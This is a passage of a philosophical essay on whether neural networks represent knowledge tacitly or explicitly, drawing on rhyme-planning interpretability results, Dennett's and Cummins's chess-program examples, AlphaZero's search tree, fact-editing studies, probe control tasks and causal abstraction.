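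Researchers got a similar result when they asked a model for the antonym of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. But they had to set the new features to six times their normal strength, and the replacement began to work only at about four times. This suggests that the model may be doing part of the job in some other way.

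### Planning a rhyme

In Lindsey and colleagues' best-known example, they asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers traced the circuit back from "rabbit", they found an important part of it on the token for the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for words that could complete the rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit", and these in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the next line. The model could instead have improvised until the end of the line and only then chosen a word that rhymed and made sense, which is what the researchers initially expected.

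To test this, they suppressed the planned words at the line break or injected other words or rhymes. Both strongly affected the probability of the last word. To find out whether the location mattered, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and amplified a feature for "green" from another poem, at one token at a time. This had an effect only at the line break.

The planned word also influenced the words that led up to it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like" in the middle of the line, and without them the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead. When the researchers let the model rewrite the whole line, taking 500 samples for each intervention, it restructured the sentence to reach the new word.

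To see how often this worked, the researchers took a random sample of 25 poems and injected "rabbit" and "green" into each. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", it had originally written a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. With "rabbit" injected, one line printed alongside the successes ends in "hare", so that feature may encode something slightly broader than the word.

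The planned word is an explicit representation in the sense needed here. At the line break, the model has a state that stands for "rabbit", and later steps use that state to choose both the last word and some of the words before it. Because the model produces several other words first, the state can't be just the output appearing a step or two early, which is always a worry with a probe on a late layer.

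It is less clear how common such plans are. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They also took as given how the model moves information between tokens, so they missed part of the mechanism in the antonym example. Some of the interventions' effects on other features agree with the graph automatically because of how the interventions work, so the researchers put most weight on changes in the model's output, which include the rhyme results.

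*What's the Plan?* (2026) extends the finding beyond one model and one tool. It uses much simpler steering techniques, which work across many language models, and studies question answering as well as rhyme. Steering could change the rhyme a model produced, such as "-ight", or its answer to a question, such as "whale", and the planning circuits resembled those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper calls this behaviour "implicit planning" because the model never writes the plan down. By Dennett's definitions, however, the plan is explicit, since a state inside the model stands for the coming word and later steps use it. The evidence still comes from tasks in which a single word or sound is a natural thing to plan, and it does not show whether the rest of a model's competence depends on features in the same way.

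## The case that knowledge can be tacit

The researchers who studied rhyming found an internal state behind a behaviour, but Daniel Dennett described a behaviour with no such state behind it. The designer of a chess program had complained to him about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program had many explicit representations, but none with a content like "I should get my queen out early".

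Cummins describes one way a program could come to have this habit, but sets it aside as boring. The program might have a rule for adopting, in certain circumstances, the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early in the game, when that piece is the queen, the program will usually bring its queen out early. The program's text never mentions queens, but when the rule applies, its memory contains the goal of bringing out the queen, so the goal is explicit. Cummins is interested in programs that never construct such a goal.

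### Three ways to bring out a queen

The habit could come from the order in which the program considers moves. Cummins imagines a programmer who wants to keep the queen at home, and so has the program consider moves by its lowest-rated pieces first and turn to a higher-rated piece only if it has found nothing acceptable. But the programmer designed the scoring of moves mainly for later in the game, when aggressive moves deserve a high score.

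Suppose the program accepts any move that scores at least 5. In the opening its best pawn move scores 2, its best knight move 3 and its best bishop move 4, because aggressive moves are hard to make so early. The rooks can't move yet, so the program gets to the queen, finds a check that scores 6, and plays it. By the time it considers queen moves, the program is in effect assuming that no other move is aggressive enough, but nothing in its memory represents that assumption. We could stop the program from bringing its queen out early by lowering the threshold from 5 to 3, even though the threshold doesn't refer to queens.

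A chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early could also depend on its opponents. The program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Good opponents respond in similar ways, so the queen comes out early in game after game. Cummins remarks that early queen deployment is really the opponent's goal. Someone could inspect every part of this program and miss the habit unless they also knew how its opponents play. Cummins compares this with directions to his house that mention only left and right turns and the number of intersections and houses to pass. Nobody could work out from them where the house is without following them, either on the ground or on a detailed map. Given a second set of directions to a friend's house, one couldn't even tell whether the two men lived at the same address.

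The third possibility is the case described earlier, in which the program executes an instruction to bring the queen out early without representing it. Cummins denies that the program therefore believes it should do so, because a belief can serve as a premise in reasoning and evidence can count against it. The instruction meets neither condition, whereas the program's representation of the board meets both if the program can learn. Because the program doesn't represent the instruction, it can't reconsider it, however often it loses its queen.

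Cummins makes the same point with appliance repair. When an appliance won't start, an expert checks the plug at once. A novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and has to infer from this that they should check the plug. A machine with the expert's rule would be faster than one with the novice's belief, and would make different mistakes. If the rule is an instruction that the machine executes, rather than an item in its memory, Cummins doesn't call it knowledge, even tacit knowledge. But he thinks such instructions are essential to explaining what the machine does, because without them its explicit representations would never lead to behaviour.

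Chandler prefers to say that the program has a tacit desire to bring its queen out, because its behaviour has that function. He compares it with a roundworm-strangling fungus, which we might naturally say wants to kill the worms. This account suits a program whose designer wanted the queen out early, but not Cummins's first two programs, where the habit is an accident that the programmer would be glad to remove.

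### The regress of rules

Cummins's examples show that a system can act on information it doesn't represent. The regress argument is meant to show that every system that follows rules must do this at some point. The argument descends from Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Achilles has two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise accepts both but asks why it must also accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles adds a third premise, which says that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this too, and asks why it must accept the conclusion given all three. Achilles needs a fourth premise, then a fifth, and so on without end, because however many premises the Tortoise accepts, it still has to infer the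 conclusion from them.

Gilbert Ryle used a similar argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the view that acting intelligently always means first considering a rule and then following it. A person can also consider a rule intelligently or stupidly, so on this view considering it intelligently would require considering another rule first, and so on without end. The same argument applies to a machine that moves a knight.

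1. Suppose that a machine can apply a rule only by consulting a representation of it.
2. To move the knight, it must then consult a statement of how knights move.
3. Consulting the statement takes some competence. The machine has to find this statement rather than the one about bishops, and work out what it implies for a knight on this particular square.
4. By the first step, the machine can exercise that competence only by consulting a further statement, about how to find and apply statements.
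5. The same is true of the further statement, and so on without end, so the machine never moves the knight.
6. Machines do move knights. So a machine must be able to apply some rules without consulting representations of them.

Dennett took up this line of thought, and Smith, who took it from him, applies it to the board as well as to the rules. We would expect a chess player to have some internal representation of the board, but we would then have to explain how she chooses a move on that internal board, which is much the same problem as explaining how she chooses one on the real board. We can't keep solving this problem by adding representations, so at some point there has to be a mechanism that just does the right thing.

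The regress argument is sound, but it shows only that some competence is tacit, not which competence. An ordinary computer can fetch, add and compare numbers because of how its circuits work, and it can read everything else from a file. A chess program could store every rule of the game and a thousand maxims of good play as sentences, with a small interpreter to apply them. Only the interpreter's competence would have to be tacit. So the regress argument can't establish that a particular network's knowledge of how knights move is tacit, let alone its judgement that one move is better than another.

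The regress argument also allows for explicit intermediate variables. It concerns the steps that take a system from one state to the next, and a system could carry out every step tacitly while writing down an explicit result after each one. Dennett's calculator, for example, does its arithmetic tacitly and represents the interim results explicitly.

Fodor required a system to represent explicitly the things it computes on, but not every rule it follows, so he could accept the regress argument without giving up much. He replied that the basic operations are built in. *The Language of Thought* compares the mind to a computer that needs a compiler to translate programs into machine language. The computer doesn't need a second compiler for the machine language, because it is built to run that language directly.

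Fodor and Dennett thus agree that there is a tacit bottom layer, but disagree about how much it includes. In a computer, this layer can be very small, because engineers design a general interpreter and leave the rest to programs. Nobody designs such an interpreter for a neural network. Training adjusts all the weights together, and no obvious boundary separates basic machinery from specific knowledge. A network's tacit layer could therefore be much larger than a computer's, though we can find out only by looking inside the network.

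### Reasons in a search tree

Smith makes another argument, about reasons rather than rules. Suppose AlphaZero plays move A instead of move B, and A is much stronger. Smith thinks we could sometimes read off from part of the system that A is better, because AlphaZero's network estimates how good a position is. But much of AlphaZero's strength comes from its search. If it chose A because a search 200 moves deep gave A the higher expected value, Smith says it represents its preference for A tacitly. It may not explicitly represent the reasons anywhere, except at the level of the entire system.

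To test this we need to know what the search stores. AlphaZero builds a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations. Each simulation follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network gives this position a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win), along with a probability for each legal move. The program then returns along the path it took. For each move on the path, it adds the new value to a running total $W$ and adds 1 to a visit count $N$. In later simulations, it chooses at each position the move with the highest

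$$\frac{W}{N} + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N}.$$

The first term is the average value the move has led to so far. The second favours moves that the network gave a high probability $P$ but the search has seldom tried. $N_{\text{all}}$ is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. On the opponent's turns the values change sign, so the search looks for replies that are good for the opponent. In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits.

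Suppose that after 100 simulations move A has 70 visits and an average value of 0.2, and move B has the other 30. B looked better at first, because the network gave the position after it a value of 0.4. Four simulations tried harmless replies and also averaged 0.4. But the other 25 went to a single strong reply and averaged −0.4. Counting all the values from the side of the player who is choosing, B's average is

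$$\frac{0.4 + 4(0.4) + 25(-0.4)}{30} = \frac{-8}{30} \approx -0.27,$$

and AlphaZero plays A.

The tree now contains the strong reply, its value of −0.4 and its 25 visits. Whenever the search selects the next move to explore, it uses the first number as the reply's value and the second as a measure of how much the reply has been searched. Both numbers are therefore explicit representations, and anyone who inspects the tree can see that B is bad because of this one reply. Unlike machine 2, AlphaZero's search saves the refuting reply without any addition to the program.

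So Smith's argument goes too far if it means that the search records no reasons at all. The tree contains particular reasons but no general ones. For example, nothing in it represents the fact that B exposes the king, or that B belongs to a type of move that usually fails.

The reasons for a choice may also be harder to isolate than in this example. If A is better because thousands of continuations are each slightly better, the tree records all of them, but we could delete any one without changing the preference. The reason for the choice is then the whole collection, which is probably closer to what Smith had in mind with his 200-move search.

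The tree also doesn't record why the network gave a position a value of −0.4, or why it rated the strong reply worth trying, so part of the explanation still has to come from the network. A policy network that plays without searching has no tree. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. He offered AlphaZero mainly as a clear proof that tacit computation exists, and it does prove that, for general reasons.

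### One cause or a hundred

If a system doesn't state the rule it follows, it's unclear what makes it true that it follows that rule rather than another with the same results. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) traces this objection to W. V. Quine, who raised it in 1970 against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Many sets of rules can fit the same sentences, so if a speaker states none of them, we need some other ground for saying that one set guides her.

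Sometimes the rule we want to attribute to a network doesn't fit its behaviour exactly. Chandler discusses a network by Paul Smolensky that answers questions about electrical circuits in accordance with Ohm's law. A network trained on a limited number of examples might follow the law only approximately. We would still be inclined to say that it tacitly knows Ohm's law, rather than the slightly different relation it computes. Chandler thinks this is because the network's function is to give answers that agree with the law.

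The philosopher Gareth Evans looked at the causes of the behaviour instead. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), he imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence consists of one name and one predicate, as in "Ann is tall", so there are 100 sentences. One theory has 100 axioms, each of which gives the meaning of one whole sentence. Another has 21, with one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so a speaker who understands all 100 sentences fits both.

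Evans proposed that a speaker tacitly knows the second theory if, for each word, she has a single state that helps explain how she understands all ten sentences containing it. She doesn't need to have the axioms written down in her head. A speaker who had learned the 100 sentences one by one, like entries in a phrase book, would have a separate state for each sentence.

The two speakers would differ after an injury or after learning a new name. If an injury destroyed the first speaker's state for "Ann", she would stop understanding the ten sentences about Ann but still understand the other 90. The second speaker would need ten separate injuries to lose the same ten sentences. If both speakers learned a new name, "Bob", from the sentence "Bob is tall", the first could understand nine more sentences about Bob without further teaching, while the second couldn't understand any of them.

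Martin Davies developed this proposal and applied it to neural networks in 1990. The common-cause test we applied earlier to machines 3 and 4 comes from his main condition for tacit knowledge, which he called causal systematicity. Here the cases might be all the sentences about Ann. The test answers Quine's objection, because two sets of rules that fit the same behaviour can predict different results when we interfere with the system.

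The result depends on which cases we group together, because machine 4 had a common cause across all cases of an endangered queen but none across all cases of an endangered piece.

The common cause in Machine 2 is not an explicit representation, but a common cause can be one. Davies wanted a notion of knowledge that required more than behaving in accordance with a rule but less than storing a statement of it. The common-cause test rules out systems that merely behave in accordance with the rule, but it doesn't distinguish tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge. If Evans's first speaker had a mental dictionary and looked up "Ann" in it every time, she would also pass. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to find out whether another part of the system reads the common cause as standing for Ann.

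### Do language models pass the test?

Davies himself thought that neural networks with distributed representations could not have tacit knowledge. Besides the common cause, he required that the system's inputs and outputs mean something, and that inputs that belong together in meaning share an internal property that sends them all to the same component. In a distributed network, the pattern of activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so Davies concluded that no shared property could send both to the same component.

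Budding replies that his last condition is too strict for language models. These models first turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens with similar meanings get similar embeddings. She proposes that similar inputs need only lie close together, since this lets the model recognise them and process them in the same way.

Closeness makes a common cause possible but doesn't guarantee one, because a network can respond quite differently to two neighbouring points. In one respect, though, language models are better placed than Budding's weaker condition suggests. A transformer's first layer gives a token the same embedding in every sentence, and only the later layers make its representation depend on context, so inputs that share a word start from a shared property. Paraphrases that use different words lack this shared starting point, so whether they have a common cause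 depends on what the later layers do.

As evidence of a common cause, Budding cites 2022 work by Kevin Meng and colleagues on how a language model recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them place by place to see which ones brought the answer back. The activations that did were mainly in the middle of the model, in layers of ordinary neurons. Meng and colleagues suggested that such a layer stores keys and values, and that the pattern for "Eiffel Tower" is a key that retrieves a value containing information about the tower. They then changed the weights of one layer so that the same key retrieved a new value, and the model gave the tower's location as Rome.

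After an edit based on one sentence about the tower, the model usually gave the new location in paraphrases as well, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. If it had memorised each sentence about the tower separately, the edit should have changed only that one sentence. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that the layer acts as a common cause for statements about where the tower is. She notes that the edits sometimes failed to carry over to a paraphrase or affected unrelated facts, and that the model, GPT-J, was an early one.

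Budding also reports a more serious difficulty. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other places in the model worked about as well as editing the places where Meng and colleagues had located the fact. Budding concludes that the method Meng and colleagues used might not reliably find the common cause, or that the fact might be spread over several layers.

An edit can also create a common cause that wasn't there before. The speaker who learned 100 sentences separately has a separate state for each of the ten about Ann. If we gave her a new mechanism that detected the name "Ann" and overrode her usual response, we would change all ten at once. An edit to the weights could override ten separate memories in the same way. Removing or altering something the network already has is a better test of how it worked before the edit, because any effect across several cases must then come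 from something they already shared.

Budding uses "tacit" more broadly than Dennett does. She holds that neural networks have no explicit knowledge of rules because they don't look rules up in a database. She counts knowledge as tacit if an observer needs special tools and interpretation to find it. She acknowledges that one could instead call a rule explicit if researchers can locate and describe it inside a network, even if finding it takes a lot of work. Dennett's definition depends on how the system uses the content, not on how hard it is for us to find.

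By that standard, if the account by Meng and colleagues is right, the model in the Eiffel Tower example stores the tower's location tacitly and represents it explicitly during recall. Between prompts, the fact exists only in the weights, and no other part of the model uses the weights as a statement about the tower. When a prompt mentions the tower, the layer produces activations that carry the tower's location, and later layers use them to give the answer.

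### Is tacit representation representation at all?

In *Tacit representation and its problems*, Ramsey (2007) argues that cognitive scientists should give up the notion of tacit representation, which he characterises as resting on a close link between a system's dispositions and the information it supposedly represents inexplicitly. He thinks they should also stop calling an internal state a representation just because it responds reliably to something.

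This verdict rests on a general demand, which Ramsey calls the job description challenge. Anyone who says that a structure is a representation should be able to show how it serves as one in the system. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009), in *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?*, report that in Ramsey's view only classical, symbol-processing theories meet the challenge. In neural networks, the supposed tacit representation belongs to the system as a whole, which has the know-how to produce the right outputs for its inputs. If tacit representation is only this know-how, then saying that a network tacitly represents the rules of chess just restates that it can play by them.

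Ramsey accepts that representations help explain what such networks do. In *Representation in classical computational theories*, another chapter of the same book, he points out that psychological models, including neural networks, convert representations into other representations. A chess model, for instance, takes in a description of the board rather than the wooden pieces. He objects to also calling the machinery between the input and the output a representation.

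Spitzer defended calling the calculator's circuitry a representation, and she extends that defence to how female crickets find a mate. Barbara Webb's research suggests that one special-purpose mechanism handles everything the task seems to require: recognising the male's song, locating it and planning a route. The female's hearing apparatus transmits the frequency of her own species' song especially well, and because the male keeps repeating the song, each burst can prompt her to turn and take a few more steps towards him. The philosopher Andy Clark thought nothing in this process deserved to be called an internal representation. Spitzer says that the cricket's body tacitly represents how to find a mate, since evolution selected it for doing so. She argues that anything that conveys information to a system is a representation of some sort, and that every intelligent system needs information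 about its surroundings.

Clark and Spitzer agree about how the cricket works, so they disagree only about what to call it. Ramsey makes a stronger objection, that talk of tacit representation explains nothing. This is fair when the only evidence for tacit representation is behaviour, but it's less fair to Evans and Davies. They require a particular component to be responsible for a particular set of cases, so we can say what would be lost if it were removed. A speaker's ability to understand 100 sentences doesn't imply that there is such a component. Ramsey could reply that the component itself provides the explanation and that calling it a representation adds nothing.

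### Smith's second thoughts

Smith reviewed his own essay for the LessWrong forum's annual review of older posts, no earlier than the end of 2025, when the essay became eligible. He stood by its general argument and wished he had given it a more confident title. He thought the argument about tacit representation was one of the parts most likely to last, though he said it came more or less straight out of Dennett.

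Smith now gave most weight to a form of the regress argument. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, he asked, how does the feature understand the concept? Philosophers call this kind of explanation the homunculus fallacy, after the idea that a person sees because a little person inside her head looks at a picture. Smith thought the argument had probably always ruled out any version of the hypothesis in which each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand.

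That seems too strong. A proponent can say that the feature doesn't understand anything and stands for Arabic, for example, because certain inputs activate it and later layers use it in certain ways. A direction could then have a single, clear meaning without any regress. The argument is stronger against the sufficiency claim, that a full list of features would explain what the model does. Smith already pointed out in the original essay that an Arabic feature might only detect Arabic letters or might also be sensitive to grammar, and that these would be very different things to explain.

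In the retrospective, Smith also distinguished a weaker view, that a network works mainly with directions but these need not mean anything to us. He called it more defensible, though he remained sceptical of it. He still thought researchers should use a network's functions to understand its representations, not the other way round, because the functions give the representations their meaning.

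## The case that explicitness depends on the reader

A third view holds that whether a system represents something explicitly depends on what will read the representation and how much work the reader may do. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh developed a version of this view in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990). He described computation as making implicit information explicit. Someone who works out that the cube root of 125 is 5, for example, moves from a description that isn't explicitly about 5 to one that is. Most readers have to compute something to get 5 from "∛125", but for a reader who knows her cubes by heart, the two descriptions are about equally explicit.

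Dennett would also say that "∛125" represents 5 implicitly, since 5 follows from it. But his definition leaves out how hard the answer is to reach, which is what matters on Kirsh's view.

### Written down or quick to use

Kirsh contrasted two views of explicitness. On the structural view, a system represents information explicitly if it contains a distinct physical item that encodes that information, as a page contains a word. On the process view, the information is explicit if the system can use it quickly.

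According to Steiner, Kirsh identified four properties that make written words seem explicit to us. A word has a definite place on the page, keeps its meaning when moved to another sentence, has a definite meaning, and has a meaning that anyone who knows the language can grasp directly. Only the last property depends on the reader, and a text can have the others without being of much use. Suppose a chess club has recorded the results of a million games in notebooks, in no particular order. The result of any game is there in plain English, but a member who wants it may have to read every entry. The result is explicit on the structural picture, but Kirsh preferred the process picture and wrote that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed".

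Kirsh's limit for "quickly" is constant time, which means that the number of steps has a fixed ceiling, however much material there is. Searching the notebooks doesn't take constant time, because two million games would take twice as long as one million. If the club numbered its games and kept game 4,017 on line 4,017, a member could go straight to that line. According to Steiner, Kirsh also requires that the reader can separate the symbols easily and identify each one trivially, and that a symbol fits within the reader's span of attention. What a symbol explicitly encodes also depends on which processes it sets off in constant time, so the same mark could encode different things for different readers.

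Machine 2, the chess program that searches, shows how the two pictures differ. Its copy of the board after move A implies that the opponent can take the queen, but the program has to go through the opponent's replies to detect this, and a board with more pieces usually allows more replies. Machine 1 stores the amount of material at risk as a number, which the next step subtracts directly.

### How strict the limit should be

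Robert Hadley replied in 1995 that Kirsh hadn't shown our ordinary distinction to be seriously confused, and that his constant-time requirement was far too strict. Hadley said it would exclude virtually every sentence of a natural language, presumably because longer sentences take longer to understand. The objection is serious because a sentence on a page is most people's first example of something explicit. Kirsh could answer that each word is fully explicit and the meaning of the whole sentence a little less so, but then explicitness would have to come in degrees.

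Martínez and Ezquerro (1998), in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, treat explicitness as a continuous dimension but keep a structural requirement, so a content can't be explicit merely because the system could somehow arrive at it. Andy Clark had already suggested two dimensions. According to Steiner, these are how easily the system can use the information and how many different ways it can use it.

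We also need degrees of explicitness for neural networks, because the constant-time criterion is too lenient for them. A policy network performs the same number of steps for every position, so anything its layers compute from the board takes a fixed time. By Kirsh's criterion, the list of pieces at the input would already represent the network's chosen move explicitly. If we instead count the steps left to compute the move, many layers remain at the input and none at the output.

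Steiner thinks that Clark and another philosopher, Hugh Clapin, went too far by making explicitness depend on access alone. On their view, knowledge stored in connection weights is explicit if the network can easily access it. Steiner objects that knowledge can be accessible without being accessed. In the Eiffel Tower example, the weights always hold the tower's location, but activations carry it only during recall, and a theory of explicitness should be able to distinguish the two. He also objects that their view excludes information that only one part of a system can use. For instance, only one part of Machine 3 reads its hidden unit, but the unit still carries the material at risk and affects the score.

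Steiner proposes that a system explicitly represents a content at a given time if a distinct physical structure occurs whose function is to carry that content. Two such structures may share neurons, but they can't consist of exactly the same active neurons at the same time. Taken literally, this would exclude two directions in superposition across the same thousand neurons, even though a later neuron can distinguish them by weighting the activations differently. Steiner does allow overlapping structures to be distinguished by how they connect to the rest of the system, but this makes his account also depend on what reads them.

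### When the probe does the work

When researchers train a probe, they add another reader. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a representation preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A strong chess engine used as a probe on a plain list of pieces and squares would predict good moves very well, but it would be absurd to conclude that the list represents good moves.

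Hewitt and Liang's remedy is the control task, which measures how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as a verb, for example. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They called the difference between the probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity.

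| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on real sentence structure and 93.0% when an arbitrary rule replaced it.

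Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

Control tasks have problems, however. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while in a control task it has one tag everywhere. The best model for the control task is therefore a pure memoriser, and the comparison with real language isn't fair. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although other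 tests in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. In a sense they can, because activations that make it easy to tell which word is present also make it easy to read any fixed assignment of tags to words. A high control score may therefore reflect the activations as well as the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks, and Barez and colleagues present them as a standard baseline. These tasks can be adapted to test a specific concern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning recover the answer when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. To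 test for this, the researchers ran a control in which they shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they were detecting something besides position.

### A decoder that can find any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a powerful enough decoder creates the same problem for interventions, which change a network's activations rather than only reading them as a probe does.

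Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables and looks for a map that translates the network's activations into those variables and back. She then runs the network on one input, replaces the value of a variable with its value for another input, translates the result back into activations, and lets the network finish. The test succeeds if the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

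Researchers usually require the map to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs if the map can be any reversible function. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so the network loses no information about the input.

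The parity task shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's first layer copies three bits, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the rest of the network adds them up and checks whether the sum is odd. We want to test whether the network implements a different algorithm, which first computes a variable $p$ that is 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and then outputs 1 if $p$ and $x_3$ differ. The network never computes $p$, but we can choose a map that translates $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ into $(p, x_2, x_3)$. The map is reversible because $x_1$ is 1 exactly when $p$ and $x_2$ differ.

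1. For the input 1, 0, 1, the map gives $p = 1$.
2. For the input 1, 1, 0, it gives $p = 0$. We put this value into the first run, which now has $(p, x_2, x_3) = (0, 0, 1)$.
3. Translating back gives the bits 0, 0, 1. The network adds them up, gets 1, and outputs 1.
4. The algorithm also outputs 1, because $p = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$ differ.

This works for every pair of inputs, so the network passes perfectly. It would also pass as an implementation of an algorithm that starts by comparing $x_2$ and $x_3$. The map computes $p$ when it translates the activations and undoes the computation when it translates them back.

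Sutter and colleagues say that requiring a linear map avoids the general problem, but it doesn't help in this small example. The direction $x_1 + x_2$ determines $p$, although no single direction gives $p$, since $p$ is 1 when this sum is 1, and 0 when it is 0 or 2. If we replace only this sum with its value for another input, the network adds $x_3$ to the new value and outputs what the algorithm would. A network can therefore pass even a linear intervention test for a variable it never computes.

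Sutter and colleagues also tested untrained language models, whose weights are random, on completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. These models can't do the task, but with a sufficiently flexible map the interventions succeeded 100% of the time. The researchers could also match the algorithm to the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task either. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a network implements the algorithm, or even that it can solve the problem.

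The dilemma in their title is that the test is uninformative if researchers allow any map, but if they allow only linear maps, they assume that networks encode information linearly. There is good evidence that some features aren't linear. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

They also found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. An untrained network may preserve all the information in a sentence, and training seems to put some of it into a form that takes less work to read. Someone who thinks explicitness depends on how hard information is to read would expect this.

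### Two descriptions of one Othello board

The Othello experiment described earlier shows that a probe's accuracy can depend on how the features are labelled. Linear probes were right only 62–75% of the time when classifying discs as black or white, but 99% of the time when classifying them as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. Lee and colleagues report the 99% figure for the network's fourth layer.

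A simplified version shows how much can depend on the labels. Suppose that, for one occupied square, one direction gives $m = 1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $m = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Another direction gives $t = 1$ if black is about to move and $t = -1$ if white is.

| $m$ | $t$ | Disc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mine) | 1 (black to move) | black |
| −1 (yours) | 1 (black to move) | white |
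| 1 (mine) | −1 (white to move) | white |
| −1 (yours) | −1 (white to move) | black |

The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ have the same sign. We saw earlier that a neuron can't read this format in one step. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, which would be 75% if they were equally common. But a probe with two hidden units can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(m+t-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m-t-1),$$

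which is 1 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. So the activations make ownership explicit for either probe, but colour only for the probe with hidden units, which has to combine two facts to get it.

Ownership is more useful to the network than colour because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when the discs are described as "mine" and "yours". The network can therefore use the same weights on every turn. Researchers who had only looked for colour could easily have concluded that the board wasn't linearly represented at all.

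### The network has its own readers

The readers that matter are the later parts of the network, which take its activations as input. A researcher's probe isn't part of the network, so information doesn't count as explicit just because some probe can read it. In the same way, the readers of the price in a spreadsheet are the formulas that fetch it, not the person looking at the screen. The next layer is special among the network's readers because it has to work with the activations as they are. We can therefore ask what its neurons can read in one step.

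So explicitness depends on a reader but isn't arbitrary. Dennett could accept this much, since his definition already required the system to interpret and use the item it stores.

It's still not obvious how much of the network counts as the reader. If we count only the next layer, the Othello network in the simplified example doesn't represent colour explicitly. If we count all the remaining layers, everything the network eventually works out is already explicit at the input, which makes the definition as uninformative as allowing unrestricted maps. The sensible course is to say how many layers the network needs to extract a content, and to call the content "explicit" only if it needs very few.

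We also have to distinguish what the next layer could read from what it does read. With suitable weights, a neuron in that layer could read any of infinitely many directions, but its actual weights, and what later layers do with its output, determine which directions the network uses.

### A standard for networks

These arguments suggest a working standard for claiming that a network explicitly represents a content. We should show that the next layer could extract the content with little computation, that the network uses the encoding as a representation of that content, and that the same encoding works across all the inputs the claim covers.

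Each requirement rules out cases that meet the others. The variable $p$ in the parity network passes an intervention test on every pair of inputs, but reading it takes a computation that the network never performs. The random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task are fairly easy to read, since a linear probe gets 71.2% of them right, but ELMo doesn't use them. Machine 4's unit for an endangered queen is easy to read and affects the output, but it isn't general enough to represent danger to every piece.

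Lee and colleagues formally define much of this standard. They separate a representation's formation (whether a feature becomes linearly readable) from its use (whether later computation depends on it). A claim of either kind must specify a model, a location in it, a feature, and a distribution $D$ over inputs.

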